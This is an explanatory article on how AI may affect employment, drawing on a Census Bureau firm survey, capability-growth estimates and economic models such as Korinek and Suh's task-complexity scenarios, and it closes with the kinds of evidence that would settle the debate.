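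Few firms say AI has changed their employment so far. In a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease.

The executives expected more to happen. On average, they predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Applied to the whole United States, this would be:

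0.007 × 163.6 million = about 1.1 million jobs

That is about 380,000 jobs a year, nearly twice the annual loss that Acemoglu and colleagues attributed to Chinese imports. The calculation is rough because the survey covered four countries and could not include firms that do not exist yet. Employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

#### Capability and use

McCrory estimates that the range of tasks AI can complete on its own doubles every four to seven months, or grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year. The share of American businesses using AI grew by less than 50% in the eleven months to October 2026. These figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to show that forecasters cannot infer the speed of job losses from the speed of technical progress.

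The kinds of jobs that have declined support this. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, found fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI but no significant change in total employment. The decline was in clerical and customer-facing jobs, not the technical jobs where AI had improved most. Employers may find it easier to cut back-office work, which they see as a cost, or demand for technical work may have grown as it became cheaper.

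### Whether the past is a fair guide

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

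Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. If that comparison is right, the way computers affected jobs is a reasonable guide to how AI will. Some occupations would shrink, but mostly over decades, so many young people could choose other careers before the jobs disappeared.

The China shock is a reason to doubt that slow organisational change always protects workers. American furniture makers lost customers without any reorganisation of their own, because retailers switched to Chinese suppliers. New companies that rely on AI from the start could likewise take customers from established firms that are slow to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is stronger in fields such as medicine, where newcomers have to follow the same rules as established firms.

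Robots may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI would displace workers. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) warns against equating the two, because only one factory can use a robot at a time, while many firms can use the same software at once. Although AI needs chips and electricity, a supplier can improve it for all its customers in a day, whereas a manufacturer has to buy and install each robot.

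#### If AI can do the new jobs too

The most important objection to using the past as a guide is that AI might also do the new tasks that appear. Predictions of mass unemployment failed mainly because people found work in new tasks as earlier machines took over old ones. Suppose machines take over 10 of every 100 tasks in a decade, while 10 new tasks appear. If only people can do the new tasks, they still have 100. If AI can do 8 of the new tasks from the start, people are left with 92.

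The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh formalize this argument in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They model work as tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages could also fall earlier if automation outpaced investment.

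Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that people would stay employed even if machines could do any job, but his argument does little to show that they would be paid well. If software can do an hour of someone's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that, unless customers prefer a human or computing power is scarce.

Economists cannot settle this disagreement with past data, because no earlier machine could learn most new tasks as soon as people invented them. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, told Chicago Booth Review that many jobs would surely disappear but nobody yet knew how many new ones AI would create.

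#### What evidence would help

Kapoor and colleagues' view would gain support if AI kept improving rapidly while hours of use and job losses rose slowly, especially in industries with few legal barriers to adoption. New occupations that employed many people, and still did after several more years of AI improvement, would be stronger evidence.

The evidence that AI job losses differ from past shocks would be stronger if new companies grew large with very few employees and took business from older ones. It would also be stronger if pay or employment fell at the same time for experienced workers in many occupations exposed to AI, particularly if the jobs they would normally move into were shrinking too. Rising unemployment alone would be weaker evidence, because a recession could cause it.

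Economists could also track new kinds of work directly, by recording which tasks firms add and whether people or AI do them. The Census Bureau's question about AI and total employment would not capture this, because a firm that gives all its new work to AI and keeps its existing staff would report no change.
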